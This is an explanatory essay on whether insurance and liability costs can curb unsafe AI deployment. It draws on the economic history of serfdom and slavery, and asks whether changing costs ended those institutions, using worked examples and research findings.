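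Insurers are starting to remove this accidental cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote three of them. According to National Law Review, the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

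By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so.

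Policies written for AI also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from hundreds of customers at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10 million each and 300 of them use the faulty model, it could owe $3 billion. But with this exclusion, the policy gives the supplier no financial incentive to prevent such a fault.

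Developers have ordinary business insurance too, but they face much larger claims. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies' potential liabilities run into tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but nobody sells it. Marsh's Nick Studer also sees "too little capacity", though he says this is changing.

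Existing policies almost certainly exclude the catastrophes that concern Trout most, including radiological harm and critical infrastructure failure. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reports. Trout's figures make this plausible. US property and casualty insurers had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, which must also cover unexpected losses from hurricanes, fires and car accidents. A single AI disaster that did $1 trillion of harm would use up nearly all of it.

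### Does refusing cover stop deployment?

A leading developer can release a system without insurance if no law requires it. Anthropic told investors that it might face significant uninsured losses, and investors still bought its shares. In the one-firm example, losing insurance would even remove the moral hazard for a developer that could pay the full damages.

A smaller company may have less choice. A consultancy with $3 million in assets might earn $300,000 a year from an AI agent that has a 1% yearly chance of making a $10 million error. The consultancy can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $30,000 a year and it would keep the agent even without insurance. But if its insurer excludes AI and a client worth $1 million in annual profit insists on liability cover that includes AI, the consultancy will drop the agent. A bank that made such cover a condition of a loan would have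 the same effect.

These insurance requirements are already common in some areas. Trout notes that AI developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber policies, and Bloomberg Law suggests that businesses write insurance requirements into their contracts with AI suppliers and customers. But a contract that requires only a general liability policy may not prevent the insured company from using an AI system that the policy excludes.

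Insurers can also stop useful work by refusing cover. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. They warn that insurers could do the same after an AI disaster. An insurer that can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones may refuse both. If 100 companies each use an AI agent that creates a net benefit of $1 million, and ten others each use one that causes a net loss of $2 million, stopping all 110 by refusing cover prevents $20 million of losses but gives up $100 million of benefits.

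Large developers can sometimes replace the missing insurance with their own promises to customers. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have offered to defend certain customers against copyright claims. A customer may reasonably trust such a promise from a company with billions of dollars, but not from a start-up. If insurers withdraw, the largest developers could gain customers, whether or not their systems are safer.

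Insurance for executives might influence even a developer that can pay its own damages. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested an insurer might deny directors' liability cover after a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary accord. Executives would then risk their own money, which would give them a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage employees from putting problems in writing.

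### Insurers that changed safety practice

Insurers have improved safety in several other industries. In 1894, they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. US car insurers paid for an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project used malpractice claims to develop advice on best practice, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

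In one study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer while tracked. This suggests that a premium can change behavior when the insurer can observe it. However, the drivers had volunteered, so the result may not apply to people or companies that would rather not be watched.

Other insurers have done little good or even caused harm. Trout cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and another that found insurers focused on teaching employers how to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than how to treat staff fairly. Insurers that cover company directors often fail to check for misconduct.

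Insurers often test an AI system before covering it, which can reveal errors the customer didn't know about. Trout thinks it is too early to say whether AI insurance policies make companies more careful. The policies cover mostly small and medium-sized product accidents, where he expects insurance to help least.

### The nuclear precedent

When commercial nuclear power began in the United States, no insurer would cover the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and committed the government to paying for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money to provide the required insurance. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and a plant's premium depends partly on what they find.

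Nevertheless, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, while the pool was insuring its operator. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the inspections. Trout finds that the pool makes a real effort to monitor plants, but he thinks the industry's response to the accident worked better. Operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. They founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants. The insurer sells policies only to members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

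Trout's AI mutual is modeled on the nuclear mutual, which mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns. Members already had good reason to prevent those losses. An AI mutual would instead cover harm to outsiders, so its members would have less reason to report their own mistakes. Nuclear plants also run for decades with much the same design, while a leading AI developer may release several new models in a year.

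Since 1975, all operators have had to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, but they pay only after the accident. Sharing these costs was not enough to make them create the mutual and the institute. Trout observes that they did so only after a serious accident, which is why he wants AI developers to pay premiums in advance.

The Price-Anderson Act limits how much nuclear plant operators must pay for an accident, and such a limit can act as a subsidy. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of doing $100 billion of harm. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, but with a liability limit of $15 billion, the operator and its insurers expect to pay only $1.5 million. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $8.5 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $5 million a year to society, but only $750,000 to the operator and its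 insurers.

A limit on liability makes the risk easier to insure because the insurer knows the most it could have to pay. Trout has argued for strict but limited liability for AI developers in a narrow set of catastrophes. He expects a high limit to do little harm because he thinks that, beyond a certain amount, larger possible damages hardly change how careful a company is. In the nuclear example, this would mean that an operator unwilling to spend more than $750,000 on the safety measure with the limit would not spend more if it were liable for the full $100 billion.

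The nuclear industry's self-regulation also depends on a government regulator that can revoke a plant's licence. In one case, the institute gave the regulator damaging information about a plant owner whose managers had resisted its advice, and the owner's two top executives lost their jobs.

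## How do economic historians test whether changing costs ended an institution?

Taxes, liability and insurance can make unsafe AI deployment less profitable, but they end it only if companies change what they do in response. Economic historians have tested similar claims about older institutions, above all serfdom, which legally bound peasants to a lord. Labour costs affected how much unpaid work lords demanded and may have affected how quickly lords freed their serfs. But after the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, serfdom declined in the west and grew harsher in the east, so changing costs alone cannot explain its end.

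### The form of the argument

In a cost-driven account, a relative cost changes, an institution stops being the best choice for the people who control it, and they abandon it. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, gives the condition for an owner who cares only about profit. Let P_f and P_s be the yearly output of a free worker and a serf. W_f is the free worker's wage, and W_s is the cost of keeping a serf, including supervision. The owner gains from freeing the serf only if

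P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

The extra output of a free worker must be worth more than the extra pay.

An invented example shows how the same rise in wages can lead a lord either to keep serfs or to hire free workers instead. A free worker produces 100 a year, while a serf produces 80 and needs 35 to live on. A plague then makes labour scarce and raises the wage from 65 to 80. It also makes serfs keener to leave, so the lord has to spend more on supervising them.

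| | Before the plague | Afterwards, if escape is hard | Afterwards, if escape is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a free worker | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Lord's profit from a free worker | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of supervising a serf | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Lord's profit from a serf | 40 | 35 | 15 |

If escape is hard, the plague makes serfdom more attractive to the lord, because free workers have become expensive. If escape is easy, he does better to free his serfs, because free labour earns him 20 while serfdom earns him 15. A practice, including unsafe AI deployment, can be less profitable than an alternative and still make money.

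Historians can test such an account by asking:

- Did the cost change, and did it change before the institution did?
- Did the controllers' profits fall, compared with what the alternative would have earned them?
- Did places with larger cost changes see larger changes in the institution?
- Did the same cost change have the same result in other countries?
- Could the people who stood to lose block the change?

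Timing alone is weak evidence, because many things change in the same century. Comparing places is more informative if they are otherwise alike. The question about blocking matters because in the example a single lord decides for himself, while in practice kings, parliaments and other lords all had a say in whether serfdom continued.

### Labour scarcity after the Black Death

By most estimates, the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. In *The Rise of the Western World* (1973), Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas argued that the resulting shortage of labour undermined serfdom in western Europe. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes similar reasoning in earlier work by the historian Michael Postan. Survivors could take over vacant farms or find work in towns, so a lord who demanded too much risked losing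 his tenants.

Serfdom had declined in most of western Europe by 1500, which is consistent with the plague having started the decline. But historians disagree about whether serfdom was getting stronger or weaker before the plague. Postan thought population growth in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had strengthened serfdom in England, because peasants had nowhere else to go. Domar thought serfdom in western Europe was already declining by 1300, because labor was so plentiful that lords no longer needed to coerce workers. If he was right, the plague cannot have started the decline.

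English landowners tried to resist the rise in wages. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped pay and restricted movement, and Parliament passed further laws later in the century. Domar considers the later measures half-hearted and ineffective. He suggests that landowners could not agree on what they wanted, because those who had lost the most peasants would have welcomed newcomers from other estates.

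### Why scarce labour can strengthen serfdom

Domar's argument starts from a country with plenty of free land. A peasant there can farm for himself, so anyone who wants to hire him has to pay him nearly everything he produces, which leaves a landowner who doesn't work with almost nothing to live on. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and non-working landowners cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. If a government wants to support a class of landowners, it has to stop peasants from moving to whoever pays most.

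He applied this to Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595. It could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land, which was worth little without peasants to work it. From 1552, the conquest of the Volga region gave peasants access to better soil, and many left the centre of the country. The soldiers wanted the government to tie the remaining peasants to the land. The richest nobles preferred free movement because they could outbid the soldiers for workers, but they had lost much of their power.

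In Russia, the cost of labour rose before serfdom arrived, and the people who might have blocked the change were too weak to do so. Domar admits that his hypothesis does little to explain England after 1348, where labour became scarce but serfdom did not return. He found no support for the idea that landowners had switched to sheep, which need fewer workers than crops, because legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

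Domar's theory takes the government's decisions as given, which is its weak point. Free land makes serfdom profitable for landowners, but serfdom arises only if the government restricts peasants' movement. Without such restrictions, free land leads to family farms, as in the northern United States.

### Opposite outcomes in east and west

In a 1976 article, the historian Robert Brenner compared countries and rejected explanations based on population altogether. Labour became scarce in both western and eastern Europe after the plague, but serfdom declined in the west while lords in the east tightened it. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, the crown and parliament passed laws between 1450 and 1500 that let lords demand more labour and restrict migration. Brenner concluded that class struggle, not the supply of labour, decided whether peasants became free.

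Klein and colleagues reply that political differences between countries can hide the effect of scarcity. For example, scarcity might add 20 days of forced labour a year everywhere, while western peasants win political changes that remove 60 days and eastern lords win changes that add 40. Forced labour would then fall by 40 days in the west and rise by 60 in the east, and comparing the two regions would not reveal that scarcity had the same effect in both. Brenner's comparison refutes the claim that scarce labour always ends serfdom, but not the claim that scarcity affects how severe serfdom is.

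Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how scarcity could work in both directions. In their model, an employer chooses an amount of force g, at a cost that rises ever faster. A worker who refuses the job receives ū − g, where ū is what he could earn elsewhere. A worker who accepts chooses an effort a, which is also the probability that the harvest succeeds, and bears a personal cost c(a). A successful harvest is worth Px to the employer, the price multiplied by the amount. If the employer pays a wage after a success and punishes failure, the wage that gets the worker to accept and make that effort is

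w = ū − g + c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a)

where c′(a) is the cost of a little more effort. Each extra unit of force lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays that wage with probability a, so force saves him more money when the worker makes more effort.

The employer's expected profit is a(Px − w) minus the cost of force. Substituting the wage shows that his choice depends on the value of the harvest, Px, and the worker's alternative, ū, only through the difference between them. **Scarce labour therefore increases coercion if it raises the value of the harvest by more than it raises what workers could earn elsewhere.** Suppose a plague raises the value of a harvest from 100 to 130. If the worker's alternative improves from 40 to 50, the difference grows from 60 to 80, and the employer uses more force. If the alternative improves to 80, the difference shrinks to 50, and he uses less.

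Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in eastern Europe, the fall in population probably raised farm prices more than it improved peasants' alternatives. This would explain Brenner's contrast and still give costs a role. But a theory with two opposing effects can fit any outcome unless somebody measures both, and Klein and colleagues write that the records needed to measure them across countries do not survive.

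### Bohemia: comparing villages under the same laws

Klein and colleagues instead compared villages within Bohemia. Their main source is a tax register from 1757 that lists the labour each village owed its lord. They had usable records for 11,336 villages, more than 95% of the total. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed about 27 days of human labour a week, or roughly two days per household.

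Klein and colleagues measured scarcity by arable land per household. In a free economy, this number would partly reflect how employers behaved, because people would move in response to harsh treatment or good wages. That was less of a concern in Bohemia, where serfs needed their lord's consent to move even to another village on the same estate, and the rules generally forbade dividing or merging farms. The researchers also allowed for differences between estates, so that a harsh lord with a lot of land would not distort the result.

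Something else, such as the kind of work a lord needed, could still have affected both land per household and forced labour. To deal with this, the researchers used a register from 1654, which they could match to 5,199 of the villages. They calculated how much land each household would have had if the farms left empty by the Thirty Years War had been occupied. They then used only the differences in land per household in 1757 that the 1654 figures could predict. This method gives the effect of scarcity if the other influences began to matter only after 1654, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

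Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour, as Domar predicted. Where land per household was lowest, 10% more land meant nearly 4% more human labour. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful and disappeared at about twice the average amount. It was much stronger when Klein and colleagues included the work of draft animals. By that measure, 10% more land meant at least 5% more work for the lord in nearly 95% of the matched villages. They suggest that lords could easily see whether a peasant's animals had turned up, whereas people could more easily avoid work.

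Nearby towns did not seem to help serfs in Bohemia. Villages close to one type of town owed more labour, perhaps because lords could sell their produce there. Bohemian towns were small, and many restricted competition from rural craftsmen, so this is weak evidence about whether the larger towns of western Europe helped peasants escape.

The study shows that scarce labour made lords demand more forced labour where the law already let them coerce peasants. It doesn't explain why lords had that power or why they lost it. Emperor Joseph II formally abolished serfdom in Bohemia in 1781, but peasants still owed forced labour until 1848.

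### Prussia: did lords free serfs when it paid?

Prussia offers evidence on how lords let serfs go. Its government began legally abolishing serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon defeated its army, but most peasants still had to buy their way out of the labour they owed. Under an ordinance of 1821, peasants with hereditary rights to their land could do this by paying 25 times the annual value of their dues, in money or land. Lords had considerable influence over the terms and pace of these settlements.

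In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (2024), Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues argue that lords with industrial property had more to gain from free workers. An overseer can force somebody to cart wood, but forcing somebody to do skilled work carefully is much harder. In their model, a lord with serfs keeps everything the serfs produce beyond their subsistence, while a lord with free workers receives only the return on his capital.

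Suppose serfs produce 100 and need 30 to live on, which leaves the lord 70. If capital earns half of the output under freedom, the lord gains from freeing the serfs only if they then produce more than 140. They are more likely to do so when each worker uses a lot of machinery, because machinery makes extra effort more valuable. One manufacturer, Johann Gottlob Nathusius, bought three estates in 1810 and 1811 and, according to his daughter, soon insisted on letting the peasants buy out their dues cheaply.

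Ashraf and colleagues tested the idea by comparing 261 Prussian counties. They used water mills per person in 1819 to measure industrial property, because the nobility owned nearly all mills and counties with more mills later had more factories. They then calculated the share of the rural population that bought its way out between 1821 and 1848.

| Effect of one standard deviation more mills, in standard deviations | On emancipation | On payments to lords |
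|---|---|---|
| Allowing for geography | +0.24 | −0.16 |
| With all other controls | +0.21 | −0.14 |
| Comparing only counties in the same province | +0.08, not statistically significant | −0.10 |

The lower payments suggest that lords in these counties were more willing to let serfs go. If serfs had simply been more eager to leave, perhaps for better jobs, they should have paid more.

However, the link between mills and emancipation largely disappears within provinces. Ashraf and colleagues reply that this comparison discards more than a fifth of the variation in mills, and that dividing the country into artificial provinces usually has the same effect. This suggests that Prussia's real provinces are not unusual. But the same result would appear if mills and emancipation both followed a broader regional pattern, so the evidence on emancipation is weaker than the evidence on payments.

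Even on the more favourable estimate, mills account for only about 11% of the variation that the full statistical model explains. Urbanisation, used here as a proxy for peasants' alternatives, accounts for about 10%. Neither explains why Prussia changed the law in 1807. Military defeat did much more to start the reform, and lords' costs then helped determine how quickly it went.

### When conduct becomes easier to measure

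In *The Institutional Revolution* (2012), the economist Douglas Allen uses costs to explain a different change. Britain long relied on practices that now look strange, such as selling army commissions, and later replaced them with salaried professionals. Allen argues that this was because conduct used to be very hard to measure. When a ship arrived late or a regiment lost a battle, the Crown could not easily tell whether to blame the commander or bad luck.

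Suppose a careful official fails 40% of the time because of bad luck and a careless one fails 50% of the time. The Crown then learns little from a failure about which kind of official it has hired. If better technology reduces the careful official's failure rate to 5%, while the careless one still fails half the time, the careless official is ten times as likely to fail. The Crown can now pay salaries and dismiss people for poor results.

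Until then, in Allen's account, it relied on people with a lot to lose. An officer who had bought his commission could forfeit its value if the army dismissed him, and an aristocrat who cheated the Crown risked his social position. Steam power and better clocks, maps and standard measures made these arrangements less necessary.

The order of events fits the idea that better measurement ended the sale of British army commissions, but it is weak evidence. Reliable marine chronometers appeared in the eighteenth century, and Britain stopped selling commissions in 1871. Measurement improved gradually over such a long period that almost any nineteenth-century reform would have followed some improvement. A better test would compare the performance of officers who did and didn't buy their commissions, decade by decade, to see whether the sales became less useful to the Crown.

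Differences within Britain give Allen some support. The navy never sold commissions, and it had other ways to control its captains, including logbooks and detailed fighting instructions. Comparisons with other countries give less support. France abolished the sale of public offices during the Revolution in 1789, 82 years before Britain stopped selling army commissions, although its measuring technology was not decades ahead of Britain's. Allen also treats duelling as part of the old system of trust. Duelling had died out in England by the middle of the nineteenth century but continued in France and Germany until the First World War, although both countries had railways and accurate clocks.

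The people who stood to lose also influenced the outcome. When the House of Lords held up the army reform in 1871, William Gladstone's government used a royal warrant to end the sale of commissions, and Parliament compensated the officers. Better measurement probably made a professional army easier to run, but it did not determine when Britain got one. Easier observation does not always favour reform, either. If Klein and colleagues are right about draft animals, it helped Bohemian lords extract more from their serfs.

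### Institutions that served the powerful

Under an efficiency explanation, an institution existed because it was the best available arrangement for the economy as a whole, which is a stronger claim than that costs matter. North and Thomas, for example, described serfdom as a kind of contract in which peasants exchanged labour for protection.

Sheilagh Ogilvie, one of the researchers on the Bohemian study, criticised this approach in a 2007 article, *"Whatever Is, Is Right"?* She argued that institutions also determine who gets what, so one that makes a society poorer can survive for centuries if it benefits people with power. In Bohemia, for example, each lord would have gained by taking in runaway serfs from other estates, so the state made lords send runaways back. It also repeatedly sent troops to suppress revolts between 1680 and 1775. A voluntary contract would not have needed this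 enforcement. Such restrictions could benefit employers. Ashraf and colleagues cite a study which found that the return of serfdom in eighteenth-century Denmark sharply reduced farmhands' wages.

If serfdom was wasteful, lords and serfs could in principle have shared the gains from ending it. In the pre-plague example, the lord earns 40 from a serf, who lives on 35. If the serf were free to work the same land for himself and produced 100, he could pay the lord 50 a year and keep 50. Both would be better off under this bargain, which is the kind Ronald Coase described.

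In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explained why such bargains fail. A lord who keeps his political power can take the payments and later bring back forced labour. If he gives up that power, the former serfs can stop paying, and he can no longer force them to pay. Neither promise is credible without somebody to enforce it. The Prussian state partly solved this problem by supervising the settlements, but only on terms that the lords could accept. Under a law of 1811, peasants with weaker rights to their land had to hand over between a third and two thirds of it. After Napoleon's defeat, the nobility regained influence, and an amendment in 1816 excluded many peasants with small farms.

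North gave up the view that changes in relative prices lead to efficient institutions, though he still regarded price changes as the most important source of institutional change. In *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), he argued that rulers choose property rights that bring them revenue and keep powerful rivals loyal, even if the economy as a whole suffers. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he added that existing institutions create groups with an interest in preserving them.

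### Costs and the price of reform

Defenders of cost-driven accounts can accept most of these objections. Politics may decide whether lords are allowed to coerce, while costs affect how much lords gain from coercion and how hard they fight to keep the right to it. In their summary of an earlier version of the Bohemian research, Klein and Ogilvie accept that politics affects forced labour but conclude that economic conditions also help shape serfdom. Ogilvie's work therefore supports a role for costs, even though she rejects the view that serfdom was efficient.

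Costs also affect how much a government must pay to overcome resistance. Suppose lords will accept abolition if they receive 25 times their yearly loss, the multiple that Prussia applied to peasants' dues. In the example, a lord loses 5 a year for each serf he frees before the plague, so compensation is 125 per serf. After the plague, if escape is hard, he loses 15 a year and compensation rises to 375. If escape is easy, he gains from freeing his serfs and needs no compensation. A king who could afford 200 per serf could buy out the lords before the plague. Afterwards, he could end serfdom only where peasants could already escape easily, or where he was strong enough to abolish it without the lords' consent.

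## Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

Slavery was still profitable for American enslavers when the Civil War ended it, and for most British enslavers when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. A lack of profit therefore explains neither event. Lower profits may have made it easier for Britain to free people in its colonies in the 1830s, and high profits help explain why southern enslavers went to war. Recent estimates suggest that slavery cost enslaved people far more than their enslavers gained.

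### Mises's claim

In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises (1949) made one of the boldest economic claims about why slavery ended, writing that "servile labor disappeared because it could not stand the competition of free labor". He thought religion and morality had little to do with it, since as many preachers had defended slavery as opposed it.

Mises argued that an owner who treats people like cattle gets only the work that cattle can do, and that people are weaker than oxen and more expensive to guard for the work they perform. If the owner wants skilled or careful work, he has to offer rewards. But Mises believed that people who do not receive the full market price of their work will never do it as well as free workers, so a business that used forced labour would lose customers to one that hired free workers.

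He also argued that someone who buys an enslaved person earns only a normal return. If a person's forced labour brings in $30 a year after the cost of food and clothing, and investors expect a 7% return, the buyer has to pay about $430 and earns 7%. The extra profit goes to whoever first captured that person. But the buyer loses $430 if the government abolishes slavery, so he has a strong reason to defend it.

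Mises's best example is ancient Rome, where landowners broke up their large slave-worked estates and let enslaved people farm as tenants because this earned the owners more. They also freed many people in return for years of payments and services.

But Mises made an exception for the plantations of the Americas and the serf estates of eastern Europe. He wrote that political institutions protected them from competition, so the market could not end them, and that political action inspired by free-market ideas did. The exception is large, because it covers both the American South and the British West Indies. It also makes the general claim hard to test, since a defender can say that the state must have protected any system of forced labour that lasted.

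Mises Wire's *Understanding the Real Costs of Slavery* repeats the general claim without the exception. It argues that states subsidised slavery by enforcing it at taxpayers' expense. This is plausible, because enslavers would have paid more to recapture people who escaped without courts and police to help them. Its figures on labour costs are less persuasive. Around 1850, hiring an enslaved person in the Lower South cost about $168 a year plus $30 for upkeep, more than twelve times what a farm labourer earned in northern India. But a Mississippi planter could not hire workers at Indian wages. The $168 also went to an enslaver, so it is evidence that owning people was profitable.

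### When force pays

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explains more precisely when employers use force. Some work mainly needs effort, which an overseer can easily see, while other work mainly needs care, which is harder to observe. Fear can make people dig faster, but it also makes them clumsy. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that only 20–25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. His model therefore predicts punishment and close supervision where effort matters most, and rewards where care does.

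Cotton and sugar plantations fit the first case. The National Humanities Center describes a gang system in which enslavers divided cultivation into simple tasks, and field hands worked in step under an overseer or driver with a whip. Vineyards fit the second, because an angry or careless worker could do a lot of damage. In Fenoaltea's figures, the vines and other improvements that one Roman worker tended had cost about five times the worker's price. In the American South in 1860, property that careless work could easily damage was worth only about a quarter of an average enslaved person's price.

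The same difference appears within mining. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while free skilled men cut it. In the gold mines of the Chocó in Colombia, where miners had to separate the metal carefully, enslavers freed unusually many people.

Fenoaltea and Mises agree about Roman agriculture but disagree about American plantations, where Fenoaltea thinks his model explains why free labour could not compete with slavery. If he is right, market competition would not have ended plantation slavery as long as most of the work depended on visible physical effort.

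British sugar provides a direct test of Mises's general claim, which implies that producers using free labour should outcompete those using slaves. Parliament freed enslaved people in the West Indies in the 1830s, while Cuba and Brazil continued to use forced labour. In 1846, Parliament began to remove the tariffs that favoured sugar from British colonies. Sales of slave-grown sugar in Britain then increased, and many West Indian planters struggled. Competition from free labour did not drive slavery out, though this does not prove that slavery was cheaper, because Cuba had other advantages, including fresh land.

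### How profitable was American slavery?

For decades, many historians believed that slavery in the United States had been unprofitable by 1860 and would soon have ended without a war. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* (1958). They treated the purchase of an enslaved person as an investor would treat any other asset and calculated the rate of return i that satisfies

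price paid = R₁/(1 + i) + R₂/(1 + i)² + … + R₃₀/(1 + i)³⁰

where each R is a year's revenue from cotton minus upkeep and supervision, over a working life of about 30 years. The price includes the land and equipment that the person worked with. If these cost $1,400 in total and brought in $100 a year, for example, the return would be about 5.8%.

Conrad and Meyer found returns of roughly 4.5–8% on most plantations, when other investments paid around 6%. The best land brought in up to 13%, and the poorest as little as 2.2%. Enslavers on worn-out land could still profit by selling people to the newer cotton states, so Conrad and Meyer counted the sale of children as income when they calculated the return on enslaved women. By this accounting, the sales made slavery viable in the older states, but they permanently separated parents from their children.

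In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman put the average return at about 10% and found it was similar in the older and newer states. They also compared farms by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted average of labour, land and capital. According to Econlib, they concluded that slave plantations were 40% more efficient than free northern farms, and that enslaved people lived at least as well materially as free urban workers.

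Critics objected to these efficiency estimates for several reasons:

- **The year.** The estimates relied on the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally good cotton harvest at a time of strong demand. Gavin Wright argued that plantations looked efficient partly because they grew more cotton than free farms did.
- **The value of land.** Land prices reflected access to markets as well as fertility, so they were a poor measure of how much useful land a farm had.
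- **The measure of labour.** If people produce 40% more because a driver makes them work 40% harder, the plantation has used more labour, not found a better method.

The third objection is the most important for judging slavery as a whole. Fogel later estimated that an enslaved person working in a gang produced as much in 35 minutes as a traditional farmer did in an hour. People endured exhaustion, injury and fear to produce this much, which an efficiency measure based on numbers of workers leaves out. But none of the objections shows that slavery was unprofitable for enslavers. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) notes that economic historians now largely accept that it was profitable.

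Their figures let us apply Domar's condition, that freeing someone is profitable only if the extra output exceeds the extra pay. Averaged across adults and children, an enslaved person produced about $60 of output in 1860 and received about $30 in food, clothing and other goods. Free farm labour in the South produced about $40, all of which went to the workers. Emancipation would therefore have lowered output by $20 and raised pay by $10, so an owner would have gained only if guarding an enslaved person cost more than $30 a year, not counting upkeep.

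Market prices also show that buyers did not expect slavery to fail. The average price of an enslaved person in 1860 was about $750, well above the $430 that an income of $30 a year would justify at a 7% return. Cotton prices had risen quickly in the 1850s, and buyers expected further gains as cotton spread west. Prices for enslaved people in New Orleans fell sharply only as secession and war approached, so the threat to slavery caused the fall in prices, not the reverse.

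### What the cotton gin did

The cotton gin replaced a great deal of forced labour, so it might have been expected to end slavery if a falling cost could do so. Most of the South could grow only short-staple cotton, whose fibres cling to the seeds. By the usual estimates, a person could clean about one pound a day by hand. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 raised this to around 50 pounds, even when cranked by hand.

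Suppose one person can grow and pick 1,600 pounds of cotton fibre in a year. Cleaning it by hand would take 1,600 days, so the crop would not be worth planting on that scale. With a cotton gin, it would take 32 days. Cotton still had to be picked by hand, so planters needed far more people to pick the extra cotton they could now sell.

American cotton production grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to around four million in 1860, and the number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million. South Carolina reopened its slave trade with Africa at the end of 1803, four years before Congress banned imports. Over the following decades, enslavers and traders moved about a million people from the older states to the newer cotton regions, often separating them from their families.

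The gin was one of several causes. British mills now spun cotton by machine and needed more of it, and the United States acquired a huge area of suitable land. But the gin removed the obstacle that had kept planters from supplying the mills. By making each enslaved worker more profitable, it gave enslavers more reason to hold people in slavery and more money to defend it.

Hornbeck and Logan argue that an invention like the cotton gin can make a society poorer once the costs to enslaved people are counted. Their central estimate is that slavery imposed a cost of $420 a year on each enslaved person. If the gin raised yearly output from $60 to $80 per person for 1,000 enslaved people, it would add $20,000. If the higher profits also led enslavers to force 100 more people into cotton work, those people would produce $8,000 and bear costs of $42,000. The gin would then cause a net loss of $14,000,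 although every enslaver would be richer.

### Williams and Drescher on Britain

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams attributed British abolition largely to the economic decline of the West Indian colonies. He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry. But after the American Revolution, the colonies lost much of their supply of cheap food and timber, exhausted their soil and produced more sugar than Britain could use or sell elsewhere. Manufacturers had once benefited from the colonial system, but they came to see the planters' protected market as an obstacle to free trade. In Williams's account, they turned against the slave trade, then slavery, and finally the sugar tariffs.

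Seymour Drescher challenged this account in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that abolition damaged a thriving part of Britain's economy. He found that the West Indies accounted for a larger share of British trade around 1807 than before the American Revolution. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had rebelled in 1791 and destroyed the plantation system of Britain's main rival in sugar. Britain had also captured Trinidad and the Demerara region of South America, which had plenty of fertile land. British ships were still carrying tens of thousands of captives a year, and merchants would hardly have financed these voyages if they had expected to lose money.

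Williams's supporters can point to a collapse in sugar prices just before abolition, when war closed much of continental Europe to British exports. Some planters in the older colonies also had little reason to want more captives sent to competitors on better land. But a slump caused by war could end with the war, and campaigners had been trying to ban the trade since the 1780s, including when profits were high.

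J. R. Ward's estimates of planters' profits, from surviving plantation accounts, help to separate the two abolitions:

| Period | Average yearly profit on sugar plantations |
|---|---|
| 1792–1798 | about 13% |
| 1799–1819 | about 10% |
| 1820–1834 | about 5% |

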